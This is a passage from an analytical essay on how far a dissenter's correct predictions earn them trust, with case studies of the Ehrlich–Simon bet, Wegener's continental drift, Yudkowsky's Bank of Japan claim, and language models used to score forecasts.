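Bouchard calls it a myth that LessWrong was early to warn of the pandemic. Her evidence that the site wasn't ahead of the experts is strong, because many leading specialists were publicly predicting a pandemic more than three weeks before the site's most prominent warning. Her evidence that it wasn't ahead of the public is weaker, because the poll she cites also found surprisingly high concern about Ebola and Zika, and people can say they are worried without acting on it.

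Gregory Lewis, a biorisk researcher who defends epistemic modesty, said in April 2020 that many effective altruists had been "comfortably ahead of the curve" compared with most non-experts, though he harshly criticized much of what they said later. Being ahead of the public doesn't count as a contrarian win if the experts already held the same view.

Dominic Cummings, then a senior adviser to the British prime minister, credits the community with convincing him that Britain had to change its policy. A commenter on Bouchard's post replied that this credit reflects what Cummings was reading. He probably never saw the same warnings from other people, so he could not have credited them.

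Individual members made clearer predictions. In late January, Matthew Barnett, who later bet against Caplan on AI, wrote that there was more than a 2% chance that the outbreak would kill over 50 million people within a year. People remember his post as an early warning. It was a reasonable one, but it doesn't count as a contrarian win, because far fewer people died and, as one reader noted, his estimate was consistent with Metaculus at the time.

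In a later note on *Concerning the recent Wuhan coronavirus outbreak*, Barnett singled out another part of the post, where he wrote that a vaccine would take about a year. Health authorities later said it would take much longer, but mass vaccination began almost exactly a year after he wrote. This is a better candidate for a contrarian win, although Barnett chose it after seeing how it turned out.

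### Scoring with language models

Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, so not many people would do the same for every well-known dissenter. Language models can now do much of the work. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer gave OpenAI's o1 a newspaper article by Asimov in which Arb had found 14 predictions. The model found 10 of them and scored 7 of those the same as Arb had. Spicer thinks it left out two of the other four because it didn't classify them as being about technology, and merged the other two with similar predictions about space.

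Across runs, o1 found 12 to 17 predictions in the article, and GPT-4o, an older model, found 6 to 17. Ten scores, seven of which matched Arb's, are also too few to show how reliable the method is, and Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's. Not every difference is the model's error, since people dispute some of Arb's scores.

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) measured errors on a larger scale. Their system wrote 1,499 questions about events in late 2025 and later looked up the answers. Three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged each question, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gave another verdict when they disagreed.

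An expert forecaster checked 100 of the questions, averaging 13 minutes on each, and found two wrong answers and two questions that the system should have declared void. The researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. Newer models may make fewer errors.

But unlike most old dissents, these were precise questions that the system had written to be easy to resolve. On their own, the Gemini copies would not have voided any of the 1,499 questions, whereas the expert voided three of the 100. A judge that almost never answers "cannot decide" will score vague statements as hits or misses.

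Reporting only how often copies of one model agree under identical instructions also makes the verdicts look more certain than they are. The two copies with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, but each disagreed with the third, which had different instructions, on at least 100.

Even a small error rate in scoring can greatly inflate a bold dissenter's record. Suppose someone makes 100 predictions and only five come true. A judge that is wrong 5% of the time will, on average, miss 0.25 of the real hits and count 4.75 of the 95 misses as hits. The record will then contain nine or ten hits, about half of them false. Checking each one by hand would remove the false ones and take about two hours, at 13 minutes each.

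## Being right for the wrong reasons

Checking that a prediction came true doesn't show whether the person had good reasons for it. But people who cite a contrarian win usually want credit for their reasons too, because they plan to use the same reasoning in the next dispute. Deciding which parts of that reasoning the success supports is called credit assignment.

### What a correct prediction confirms

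Imagine three people in 2006 with different theories about house prices. One thinks banks have been lending recklessly. Another thinks prices move in cycles and have peaked. The third agrees with the consensus that houses are fairly priced. A listener starts with the probabilities in the table, and then prices fall sharply. The last column shows the listener's updated probabilities, calculated with Bayes' rule.

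| Theory | Before | Chance of a fall | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless lending | 10% | 90% | 45% |
| Cycles | 10% | 70% | 35% |
| Fair prices | 80% | 5% | 20% |

The fall is strong evidence against the consensus, but it hardly helps the listener choose between the two dissenters, because both predicted it. The odds between their theories have moved only from 1:1 to 9:7. To separate them, the listener needs evidence on which their theories disagree. Suppose mortgages granted without income checks default far more often than others, which was 90% likely under the lending theory and only 30% likely under the cycle theory. The odds then rise to nearly 4:1 in favor of the lending theory. Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky have a real dispute of this kind about the Go-playing program AlphaGo. They agree that it won but disagree about whose theory of AI progress its success supports.

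A prediction can be right in some parts and wrong in others. Someone who said house prices would fall may have been right about the direction but wrong about the size, timing or cause. They may also have taken the idea from somebody else.

### The Ehrlich–Simon bet

The bet between Julian Simon and Paul Ehrlich shows how hard it can be to assign credit even when nobody disputes who won. Ehrlich expected a growing population to use up resources and drive prices higher. Simon expected shortages to raise prices only for a while, because high prices would lead people to use less, recycle, find substitutes and look for new supplies until prices fell below their earlier level.

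Simon let Ehrlich choose the raw materials and any period longer than a year. Ehrlich and his colleagues John Harte and John Holdren chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper, they bought $200 worth of each at the prices of September 29, 1980. Simon would pay the difference if the metals cost more ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's group would pay it if they cost less.

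All five metals in the Simon-Ehrlich bet became cheaper in real terms. Tin and tungsten fell by more than 60%, copper by about 20%, and nickel and chromium only slightly, according to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025). Together, the metals fell by about 36% in real terms, because they still cost about $1,004 in 1990 while consumer prices had risen by 57%, according to Cato Unbound's *Resources Are More Abundant Than Ever, and People Are the Reason* (2021). The cheque for $576.07 that Ehrlich sent Simon seems to imply a fall of 58%, but that compares 1990 dollars with the original $1,000 in 1980 dollars.

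Simon correctly predicted the direction of every metal's price. He was a little lucky with the timing, because nickel and chromium would both have been above their 1980 prices if the bet had ended in 1989. He hadn't predicted the size of the fall, so he gets no credit for that. Many mainstream economists also thought markets would overcome shortages, as Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026) points out, so he was dissenting from Ehrlich and other worried scientists more than from his own profession.

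The mechanism is harder to judge. The Adam Smith Institute's *Explaining the Ehrlich Simon bet once again* gives a different cause for each of the three largest price falls. Copper became cheaper because miners adopted a technique for extracting it from oxide ores, tin because an international agreement to keep its price high collapsed, and tungsten because China began to mine and export more. Simon predicted none of these events. The institute replies that he didn't need to, because he was betting only that enough such events would happen, just as an insurer doesn't need to know which houses will burn down.

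This is a fair defence, but the three causes don't support his theory equally. The copper technique is a clear example of the ingenuity Simon had in mind. Tin is a mixed case, because its high price had also encouraged new mines in Brazil and led manufacturers to package food in aluminium and plastic. Tungsten's fall in price had more to do with Chinese politics. Yet tin and tungsten account for about two-thirds of the basket's fall in price. Weak demand may also have contributed. Resources' *The Global Slump in Metals* describes metal prices sagging while consumption fell or stagnated.

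### Rerunning the bet

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, concluded that in any gamble it is better to be lucky than good. They repeated the Simon–Ehrlich bet with the same five metals for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of the 98 bets, with an average return of 10.5%. The 1980s were among his 15 worst periods.

Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, treated the bet as a short sale by Simon of Ehrlich's metals. A short seller sells borrowed assets and profits if they are cheaper when it is time to buy them back. In these terms, Ehrlich had made a risky investment in only five assets. A broader selection might have saved him a few hundred dollars, but he would still have lost. Emmett and Grabowski also simulated metal prices, and *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022) quotes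 their result that Simon would win the same bet only 37% of the time.

Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy defend Simon in *Luck or Insight*, published by Human Progress. They measure the metals' prices by the time a blue-collar worker would have to work to buy them. They also apply a clause in the original contract that cancelled the bet if the United States was at war on its end date.

| Analysis | Bets | Simon wins |
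|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues, adjusted for inflation | 98 ten-year periods | 38.8% |
| Kiel and colleagues, adjusted for inflation | 83 twenty-five-year periods | 41.0% |
| Emmett and Grabowski | Simulation | 37% |
| Human Progress, in hours of work | 110 ten-year periods | 54.2% |
| Human Progress, without war years | 73 ten-year periods | 69.9% |

The last figure is the least convincing. Pooley and Tupy count the War on Terror as a war, which removes years after 2001, and metal prices rose sharply in the 2000s. When Kiel and colleagues (2010) added data for 2008, the period from 1998 to 2008 was Ehrlich's best. Pooley and Tupy also measure prices in hours of work, but the two men bet on prices adjusted for inflation, and wages can rise for reasons unrelated to metals.

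However, the 61.2% is weaker evidence for Ehrlich than it looks. The periods overlap so much that a single boom can decide several of the 98 bets. The twentieth century contains only ten separate decades, and Simon won five of them in an earlier study that Kiel and colleagues cite. Five wins in ten gives a 95% Wilson interval from 24% to 76%, which is too wide to show which of them was the favourite. Ehrlich also chose his metals for the 1980s, and might have chosen others in 1900.

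The bet began in 1980, after a decade in which metal prices had mostly risen, as historian Paul Sabin notes in *Betting the Future of the Planet* (2013), a chapter of his book about the bet. Simon's theory predicts that prices will fall after such a rise, but so does regression to the mean.

Ten years is a short time to test either theory. Even when prices are measured in hours of work, in which the basket became 87% cheaper between 1900 and 2019, Simon would have lost almost half of the ten-year bets. Suppose, for illustration, that prices fall in half of all decades if Simon is right about the long run, and in a quarter if Ehrlich is. Simon's win then favours his theory over Ehrlich's by only 2 to 1, and doesn't favour it at all over the idea that prices wander without any trend.

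Long-run prices are a better test. The world now produces 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900 and 250 times as much nickel, yet Our World in Data finds that the real prices of the five metals have changed surprisingly little. This roughly matches Simon's claim that the cost of raw materials would not rise in the long run, and it is hard to reconcile with Ehrlich's view. The choice of dates still matters. Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* finds that Simon would have been ahead for the first 99 years of a bet made in 1900, but that only copper and nickel were cheaper in 2024 than at the start. Simon may therefore have been lucky to win the bet and still mostly right about metals.

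Ehrlich didn't accept that the result counted against him. According to the environmental scientist Donella Meadows, he said, "I still think the price of those metals will go up eventually." But a friend wrote in an obituary on Legal Planet that Ehrlich later admitted he hadn't known enough economics in 1980 to understand how markets can drive prices down.

The friend argues that the 15 bets Simon refused in 1995 were a better test, because many of them concerned things without a market price, such as a stable climate. This is a good reason not to extend Simon's success with metals to the environment in general. The mechanism he relied on depends on high prices, and nobody pays more for clean air when it becomes scarce.

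Some of the bets Simon refused would have been poor tests of either theory. Caplan points out in *Truth Serum* that people burn less firewood as they get richer, so Simon should also have expected firewood per person to fall. The results also depend on the period measured. Ehrlich and Schneider would have won the bet that AIDS deaths would be higher in 2004 than in 1994, but deaths later fell steeply. *Care to Wager Again?* (Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak, 2021) concludes from the longer trends and Simon's preferred measures of welfare that events have largely vindicated his optimism. But even over the longer period, Simon trails nine to three on the bets as Ehrlich and Schneider wrote them.

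### Wegener's continents

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. He pointed to the matching coastlines of Africa and South America and to similar fossils and rocks on both sides of the Atlantic. He was much less successful at explaining what moved the continents. He suggested the tides and a force from the Earth's rotation, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these were far too weak.

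Geologists accepted that continents move in the 1960s, more than thirty years after Wegener's death, when studies of the ocean floor showed new crust forming and spreading outwards. The continents travel on plates that include parts of the ocean floor, whereas Wegener thought they ploughed through it. He also believed that Greenland was moving away from Europe by metres a year, when the real figure is a few centimetres.

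The discoveries of the 1960s vindicated Wegener's conclusion that continents move, but not the forces he had proposed to explain the movement. They also supported his reading of the fossils and rocks, which had never depended on those forces. Many of his opponents had explained the fossils by supposing that land bridges once crossed the oceans and later sank. Someone assessing his next idea would have had good reason to take his geological evidence seriously and to ask a physicist to check any mechanism he proposed.

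### How outcomes colour judgements of reasoning

People struggle to separate good outcomes from good reasoning. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that had an 8% risk of killing the patient. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, even though the students knew the risk and had been told to judge only the thinking. When Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether the outcome should matter, seven said no, but those seven had still given better ratings after good outcomes.

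In 2023 Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated this experiment with 692 people and found the same bias.

In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man chose a guaranteed $200 over a gamble. Participants rated him more highly if the gamble would have lost. A dissenter may benefit in the same way when the experts' advice turns out badly, regardless of how well the dissenter reasoned.

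Their last experiment comes closest to the way people use a record. They asked 111 students to imagine that another student was choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them. A red card would win them $20 each. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other, the mystery deck, had an unknown mixture. In one version, the other student drew a red card from the mystery deck, put it back, then drew a red card from the other deck. Of the 29 students who read this version, 13 became more willing to let the other student make the next choices and one became less willing. In the version where both cards were black, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

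The winner made the worse second choice, and the loser was right to switch. A red card suggests that the mystery deck contains more red cards than black. If every mixture was equally likely beforehand, the chance of another red card is two in three, so the winner should have stayed with that deck.

Baron and Hershey think an outcome is useful evidence when the decision-maker may have known something that the judge doesn't, or when it helps to estimate probabilities for similar future decisions. Both are often true of people who disagree with experts, so an outcome can be evidence about their judgement. It should count for much less when the judge already knows everything the contrarian relied on.

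### Borrowed dissent

Even a dissenter who has the right conclusion and the right mechanism may not have worked out either. Yudkowsky's view of Japan, for example, relied on Scott Sumner's economics. Siding with the right dissenting expert shows skill at picking experts, which is different from skill in the subject.

In 2005 the journalist John Tierney, who had written about the Ehrlich–Simon bet, joined Simon's widow, Rita, in a similar bet against the banker Matthew Simmons. Simmons bet that oil, then about $65 a barrel, would average more than $200 in 2010, but it averaged $80. Tierney deserves credit for doubting an extreme forecast, but he could do that without knowing much about oil fields, and he was relying on Simon's theory.

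When two groups of experts disagree and each is equally likely to be right, a person who knows nothing will choose correctly half the time. If a skilled picker chooses correctly 75% of the time, each win multiplies the odds of skill by only 1.5 (the likelihood ratio). With the 1:99 starting odds from the earlier two-type model, skill would become more likely than not only after 12 straight wins.

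Wins that come from adopting someone else's view are rarely independent of one another. If a thousand readers adopt one economist's forecast and it comes true, their thousand wins all rest on one correct forecast. A reader who wins five related disputes by following the same economist has mostly shown that the economist was a good choice.

Skill at picking experts is still valuable, since most people have to rely on experts for almost everything. But it works only when some expert already has the right answer. It also gives little reason to trust someone who applies an expert's theory to a question the expert has never considered. To check whether someone can do more than pick experts, a listener can look for cases where they disagreed with their favourite expert and turned out to be right.

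### Success without a good explanation

Someone with a long record of success might reply that their reasons don't matter. A doctor who reliably makes the right diagnosis deserves trust even if she explains it badly, and the calculations of skill from wins and losses don't depend on explanations.

This reply is strongest when the record is long. Suppose that half of skilled dissenters explain themselves poorly, compared with 90% of ordinary ones. A poor explanation then multiplies the odds of skill by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, which lowers them slightly more than one loss does in the two-type model. The chance of skill falls from about 50% to 35% after five straight wins, but only from 99% to 98% after ten. Few dissenters have ten independent wins, so for most of them the quality of the explanation still matters.

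An explanation also helps a listener decide which future cases are similar enough for the record to apply. The doctor's new patients tend to resemble her earlier ones, but each new dispute with experts may be about something different. Because Simon explained why he expected metals to get cheaper, a listener can see that his argument applies to other goods with a market price and is much weaker for clean air. If he had won the bet on a hunch, a listener couldn't tell from the win where to stop trusting him.

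## The Bank of Japan: was the dissent confirmed?

Yudkowsky's claim about Japan is only one dissent, and he took it from others. It is still worth examining because Japan went on to try the policy its critics wanted, which governments rarely do, and economists have since estimated the policy's effects. Some parts of the claim held up much better than others.

### What the critics wanted

A central bank normally responds to a slump by cutting short-term interest rates, which makes borrowing cheaper and encourages spending. The Bank of Japan could no longer do this at the end of the 1990s, when its rate was already zero and the economy was still weak (Chuo University, 2026). From 2001 to 2006 it tried quantitative easing, which means creating money to buy assets such as government bonds. Diamond (2023), a Japanese business magazine, lists another easing programme from 2010 to 2013.

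Foreign critics thought the Bank was far too timid. Ben Bernanke, a Princeton professor who later ran the US central bank, made the case in *Japanese Monetary Policy* (1999). Overall prices in Japan were slightly lower in mid-1999 than at the end of 1991. Bernanke argued that prices would have been rising if the country's only problem had been a limited capacity to produce things. Flat prices suggested that people were spending too little.

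They also hurt borrowers. In an extreme case that Bernanke worked out, someone takes out a loan in 1991 expecting 2.5% inflation and land prices that rise by 5% a year. By 1999 the debt is 22% larger in real terms than the borrower expected, and the land securing it is worth 42% less. People in that position can't easily borrow or spend more.

Paul Krugman had argued in 1998 that the Bank should promise years of inflation and make people believe it. Adam Posen, who also criticized the government's budget policy, wanted an inflation target. Bernanke once suggested aiming for 3% to 4% inflation, according to Sumner's blog post *The two Ben Bernankes*. Sumner wanted central banks to target nominal GDP, the total value of what a country produces, not adjusted for inflation.

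These proposals rely on the real interest rate, which is the stated rate minus expected inflation. A company that borrows at 1% and expects prices to fall by 1% a year has a real rate of 2%. If it expects prices to rise by 2% a year, its real rate is −1%, and many more investments become worthwhile. A central bank that can't cut the stated rate can still try to raise expected inflation. Wages matter too, because employers find it hard to cut them. When spending is weak, employers hire fewer people instead, and more spending brings those workers back.

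But the gain in output is temporary. Once wages and prices have adjusted, extra money only makes everything more expensive. Economists call this the long-run neutrality of money, which both Sumner and his opponents accept.

The Bank of Japan adopted a 2% inflation target in January 2013. In April, under its new governor Haruhiko Kuroda, it announced that it would double the monetary base (cash plus the reserves that commercial banks hold with it) in about two years. The Bank's staff paper *Quantitative and Qualitative Monetary Easing* (2015) describes the same mechanism: a firm commitment to the target would raise expected inflation, bond purchases would lower long-term rates, and real rates would fall.

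### What Yudkowsky claimed

The footnote that John questioned called Japan's monetary policy "utterly deranged". Yudkowsky was more specific in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), where he wrote that Japan had gone without "trillions of dollars of real economic growth" because of a mistake that even a non-professional could see by reading economics blogs.

He also reported, as a test, that real GDP (output adjusted for inflation) grew by 2.3% immediately after Kuroda's easing, "where the previous trend was for falling RGDP". He concluded that a lack of money had kept the economy that far below capacity. For more recent news he referred readers to O'Brien's *Japan proved printing money can be a great idea* (2017), a newspaper article that credited the new money with much of the fall in unemployment to 2.8%, its lowest level in 22 years.

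### Barnett's objection

Matthew Barnett, who bet against Caplan on AI, compared these statements with official data in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023). He found that real GDP had not been falling before 2013, except during the global financial crisis. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, but he saw no significant change in the trend after Kuroda took over. O'Brien's article contained no figures for real GDP. Barnett also saw little effect on unemployment. Inflation, the Bank's actual target, had no sustained rise until 2022. It jumped briefly in April 2014 because the government raised the sales tax.

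Barnett objects that Yudkowsky presented the data as confirming his own view when they didn't. Barnett doesn't argue that the Bank was wrong to create more money, and he knows of no strong disagreement between himself and Sumner.

Sumner replied to Barnett that the policy had raised real GDP, but that "trillions of dollars" seemed excessive. He pointed out that share prices had reacted as if growth would improve and that unemployment had fallen well below its level in the small boom of 2006. The working-age population had also been growing much more slowly, if at all, so steady GDP growth could hide an improvement. Sumner thought Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong. Barnett roughly agreed, and said it was plausible that the policy had a modest benefit for several years, which was much less than the book had claimed.

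Sumner also judges the policy by a different measure, nominal GDP. In *Abenomics after 5 years* (2017), he gave it a B+, mainly because nominal GDP had recovered after trending downwards. Prices had risen by about 5% in five years, which was better than deflation but well short of the target. A reader of Barnett's post pointed out that Yudkowsky had therefore checked the wrong number. In Sumner's theory, the Bank can control nominal GDP, but the effect on real growth depends on how much spare capacity the economy has. If so, Yudkowsky had picked a good economist but partly misunderstood what his theory predicted.

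### Did the Bank ever try it?

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders argue that the Bank never created enough money to meet the condition of his claim. It missed its inflation target for years, so the claim remains untested and should count as neither a win nor a loss.

Yudkowsky's other writing supports this reading. He wrote an imaginary dialogue with a central banker, which Sumner praised on Econlib (2017). In a line quoted by a reader there, the banker protests that flat prices don't prove he has created too little money, and Yudkowsky's reply begins "Actually". The reply implies that flat prices do prove it, and by that standard the Bank of Japan was still creating too little money when *Inadequate Equilibria* came out.

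However, if the Bank never did what Yudkowsky wanted, the growth of 2013 can't confirm that he was right to want it. This defence also makes the claim difficult to refute, because anyone can explain a disappointing result by saying that the Bank should have created even more money.

Barnett replied that even a partial test was informative. The Bank set out to double the monetary base, and if the old policy had been costing Japan trillions, even an incomplete correction should have had a large, visible effect. This is a strong argument that the old policy cost less than Yudkowsky claimed, but a weak one that loosening it didn't help, because a small benefit would be hard to see on a graph of GDP.

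### What the easing achieved

To detect a small benefit, economists have to estimate what would have happened without the policy. The Bank published its own estimate in December 2024, as part of a review of 25 years of monetary policy. The main figures come from a paper by the Bank's economists, *Measuring Policy Effects since the Introduction of Quantitative and Qualitative Monetary Easing* (Haba, Izawa and colleagues, 2025). It constructs hypothetical paths for interest rates, expected inflation and other financial variables without the easing, feeds them into the Bank's model of the economy, and compares the result with what actually happened.

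Fujita, Iiboshi and Shintani (2026), who are independent of the Bank, used a different method in *Macroeconomic Effects of Unconventional Monetary Policy in Japan*. They used three announcements that surprised investors, in April 2013, October 2014 and January 2016, to separate the effect of monetary policy from everything else that was moving interest rates, output and prices. They then calculated how the economy would have developed without the policy shocks.

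To compare the results with "trillions of dollars", the table converts them into totals for the whole period. It assumes a GDP of 545 trillion yen, roughly the level in 2017, and an exchange rate of 110 yen to the dollar. Both varied, so the totals are approximate.

| Estimate | Period | Average effect on GDP | Total | Average effect on inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haba and colleagues | April 2013 – June 2023 | +1.3% to +1.8% | $0.7–0.9 trillion | +0.5 to +0.7 points |
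| Fujita and colleagues, main version | April 2013 – March 2024 | +1.0% | $0.5 trillion | +0.2 points |
| Fujita and colleagues, other measure of policy | April 2013 – March 2024 | +1.2% | $0.7 trillion | +0.3 points |

So about a decade of easing produced between half a trillion and a trillion dollars of extra output, which is a large sum but not trillions. A gain of $2 trillion over the Bank's period would have required GDP to be almost 4% higher on average, more than twice the Bank's highest estimate.

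Both sets of figures are open to doubt. The Bank was assessing its own policy with its own model, and its estimate depends on how the model assumes people respond to lower rates. Fujita and colleagues call their effects significant on the basis of 68% intervals, a looser standard than the usual 95%. When they used an older method that doesn't rely on the surprise announcements, easing appeared to lower inflation and share prices at first, which makes little sense. But the surprise-based method may also miss some of the benefit, because it measures only unexpected changes in policy, and investors had been expecting easier money since Shinzo Abe campaigned on it in late 2012.

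Other studies disagree about whether the easing worked. *The Macroeconomic Effects of Japan's Unconventional Monetary Policies* found persistent increases in output and inflation, which became larger after 2013. Ohta (2019) found significant effects from the policies before 2013 but none from Kuroda's. If Ohta is right, the policies Yudkowsky criticised were more successful than the ones he praised. Most of these estimates are positive, but none comes close to a transformation of the economy.

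The Bank also admitted in the review that it had failed to persuade people to expect 2% inflation. Tsuru argues in *The 2% Price Stability Goal Was Too Challenging* that Japanese companies and workers had become used to prices and wages that didn't rise, and that no promise from the central bank could change this on its own. He thinks 1% would have been a better target. This is also a problem for the critics of the 1990s, whose remedy relied on changing expectations. Kuroda called the missed target "regrettable" when he left office in 2023, as Leika Kihara reported for Reuters, though he still considered the easing appropriate.

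None of these figures accounts for the harmful side effects of the easing. By September 2024 the Bank owned more than half of all Japanese government bonds, and economists quoted by Arab News blamed the easing for looser control of public spending and delays in restructuring weak industries. Takahide Kiuchi, who sat on the Bank's policy board for five years, complains in Kiuchi (2025) that the Bank hardly tried to measure such side effects. He thinks the underlying problem was slow productivity growth, which a central bank can't fix.

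### Inflation arrives

Inflation rose above 2% in April 2022, nine years after Kuroda's first announcement. ADBI's *Bank of Japan's unconventional monetary easing brings global recognition* attributed this mainly to commodity prices and a weak yen, and warned that it might not last, but it has. On October 30, 2026, the Bank said that underlying inflation had "generally" reached 2%, almost 14 years after it set the target, which it had hoped to reach in two years, according to Xinhua's *Japan's central bank keeps interest rate unchanged, says inflation target generally achieved* (2026). Its interest rate is now 1.25%, the highest in 31 years. The Bank expects consumer prices other than fresh food to rise by 2.5% this fiscal year and 2.6% the next, according to EconoTimes' *BOJ Holds Rate Around 1.25%* (2026).

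These figures refute the claim that Japan could never escape deflation. They are much weaker evidence that creating money was the way to do it, since the main trigger came from abroad. Kazuo Ueda, Kuroda's successor, argues in *Achievement of the 2 Percent Price Stability Target and Japan's Economy* (2024) that the easing helped to end deflation in the mid-2010s and increased the demand for workers. In his account, labour was already scarce when import prices rose sharply, and companies started to raise prices and wages. The weak yen is also partly a result of monetary policy, because low interest rates in Japan encourage investors to hold other currencies.

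Higher inflation hasn't brought fast growth. The Bank forecasts that real GDP will grow by only 0.7% in the next fiscal year. This suggests that a shortage of money was not the main reason for Japan's slow long-run growth, though the economy may have had spare capacity in 2012 that has since been used up.

In the original argument, John seems to have been at least partly right about the ageing population. One early reader of *Inadequate Equilibria* noted that from 1992 to 2007, GDP per working-age adult grew by 1.4% a year in Japan and 2.0% in the United States, so much of the apparent gap between the two countries was demographic. John's point about how few women worked is less clear-cut. Ueda says that more women and older people took jobs as the economy improved, which suggests that their absence had been partly due to weak demand.

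### Scoring the claim part by part

Yudkowsky was probably right about the direction of the effect, since most of the estimates suggest that easier money helped. Share prices offer another check. In the book, he says that investors already knew the Bank's policy was bad and had priced Japanese shares accordingly. If so, shares should have risen whenever the Bank surprised investors by easing. Japan's main share index rose by 2.2%, 4.8% and 2.8% on the days of the three announcements that Fujita and colleagues studied. These rises support his view but aren't conclusive, because a weaker yen increases exporters' profits in yen, and the Bank was itself buying shares through investment funds.

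The claimed size of the loss is much harder to defend. The table estimates what the new policy gained, while Yudkowsky was talking about what the old one had cost, which could be more. We can check his claim with his own figure of 2.3%. An economy of Japan's size running that far below capacity loses about $115 billion a year, so it would take over 17 years to lose $2 trillion. "Trillions" is therefore possible if the Bank kept the economy that far below capacity for most of the two decades before 2013. But one mistake is unlikely to have done this. The Bank would have had to keep making new ones, because money is neutral once wages and prices adjust, and they would have adjusted to a single mistake long before then.

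Bernanke's figures are more favourable to Yudkowsky. He cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that Japanese output was 4.6% below potential in late 1999. A gap that large would cost $2 trillion in about nine years. He also calculated that GDP would have been 13.6% higher if it had grown by 2.5% a year since 1991, partly because companies would have invested more. However, he didn't blame all of this on the Bank, because he thought Japan also had serious structural problems. He also thought that monetary policy in 1999 was failing to offset weak spending rather than causing most of it. The loss may have been trillions of dollars, but nobody has tested this, and Yudkowsky presented it as established.

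The test he offered fails almost completely. Real GDP had not been on a falling trend, and one good year would be weak evidence even if it had. In the data Bernanke collected for 1991 to 1999, growth exceeded 2.3% in three years out of nine, all before the Bank adopted anything like Kuroda's policy. If such a year had a one in three chance without the new policy, it could favour the policy by a likelihood ratio of at most 3, even if the policy made it certain. Such growth would have been somewhat less likely by 2013, when the population was older, but other things also helped that year, including government spending and a recovery abroad.

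The growth also came too soon. Fujita and colleagues estimate that when easing lowers the ten-year interest rate by a tenth of a percentage point, GDP gradually rises by up to 0.4%, peaking after three years. The announcement of April 2013 lowered that rate by about this much on the day. Even if expectations of easing had already lowered it by the same amount, the easing could explain only a small part of the growth in its first year. Yudkowsky also chose the test after seeing the result. As he recounts it, he called the policy deranged in his footnote but did not predict what would happen to GDP if the Bank changed it.

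Many experts outside the Bank's board already agreed with Yudkowsky. In 1999 Bernanke called it "conventional wisdom" that very poor monetary policy was to blame for much of Japan's trouble. Yudkowsky himself says that Nobel laureates had criticised the Bank, that previous Japanese governments had hinted it should create more money, and that investors agreed with him. He concedes that when a government does try something he favours, it will tend to be one of his most mainstream ideas.

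The win is therefore very weak evidence of his judgement. Suppose 80% of non-economists who read economics blogs would have sided with the Bank's critics, simply because so many famous economists were among them, and 95% of especially good judges would have. Being right about the direction then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, which would raise the chance that he is skilled from 1% to 1.2% in the earlier two-type model. Someone who had also predicted the size of the effect in 2013 would deserve far more credit. They would have had to say that GDP would be 1% or 2% higher and inflation would stay well below target, when both the Bank and its critics expected larger effects.

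Some of Yudkowsky's readers reply, fairly, that the example only illustrated the book's argument about incentives, which could be right whatever happened in Japan. But that doesn't help his record. Barnett points out that Yudkowsky presumably searched his memory for times when he had known better than the experts, and this was the first example he used. Yudkowsky calls it cherry-picked. If it was among the best he had, a listener should expect his other wins to be less impressive on average until somebody checks them.

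## Whether a record carries over to other fields and longer horizons

A person who has earned trust on one subject often asks for it on another. Yudkowsky's example of knowing better than the experts is about central banking, but he is far better known for his warnings about AI. How much a record in one field supports a claim in another depends on transfer, the extent to which accuracy in one field or time horizon predicts accuracy in another.

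In the two-type model used earlier, a dissenter with five straight wins had about a 50% chance of being skilled and a 35% chance of being right next time. Suppose the next dispute is in a different field, where again one dissenter in a hundred is skilled. If half of the people who are skilled in the first field are also skilled in the second, the dissenter's chance of being right falls to 28%. If only one in ten is, it falls to 22%, barely above the 20% for someone with no record.

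### The correct contrarian cluster

Yudkowsky argued in *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* (2009) that a record in one field carries over to others. He thinks some people have a general taste for unpopular views, so someone who believes explosives brought down the World Trade Center is probably more likely than average to believe in homeopathy. Among these contrarians, he hopes to find a smaller group who dissent because they reason well and therefore tend to be right about several unrelated disputes.

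He suggests finding this group by polling ten thousand educated people on a long list of contrarian views, including a few "anchors" whose truth is certain. If the people who got the anchors right also took cold fusion more seriously than other contrarians did, he would look into cold fusion. A simpler version would be to ask a thousand economists about quantum mechanics, then check whether those who answer correctly make different predictions about the economy than the rest. He knew of no survey like this.

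The anchors are the weak point. Yudkowsky's three were atheism, the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, and the denial that there could be "zombies", creatures physically identical to people but without consciousness. No observation has settled any of these, and plenty of physicists reject many-worlds. Anyone who calls people correct because they share his views on such questions is making the same mistake as Elga's friend at the racetrack, who counted his own opinion as proof of his skill. Yudkowsky admits that the three anchors have more in common with each other than with a subject like diet. Yet diet was one of his examples of why finding the right contrarians matters, and he mentioned Gary Taubes as a critic whose kind of argument made him take notice. Yudkowsky later gave up Taubes's theory of obesity.

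Scott Alexander developed the idea in *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015). People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he asks whether people who are right about one controversy also tend to be right about others. He would score only departures from expert consensus, because otherwise people who always agree with the experts would come out near the top. One of his examples is the once-fringe theory that people settled the Americas before the Clovis culture. Economists who accepted it when it was unpopular might deserve slightly more trust about economics.

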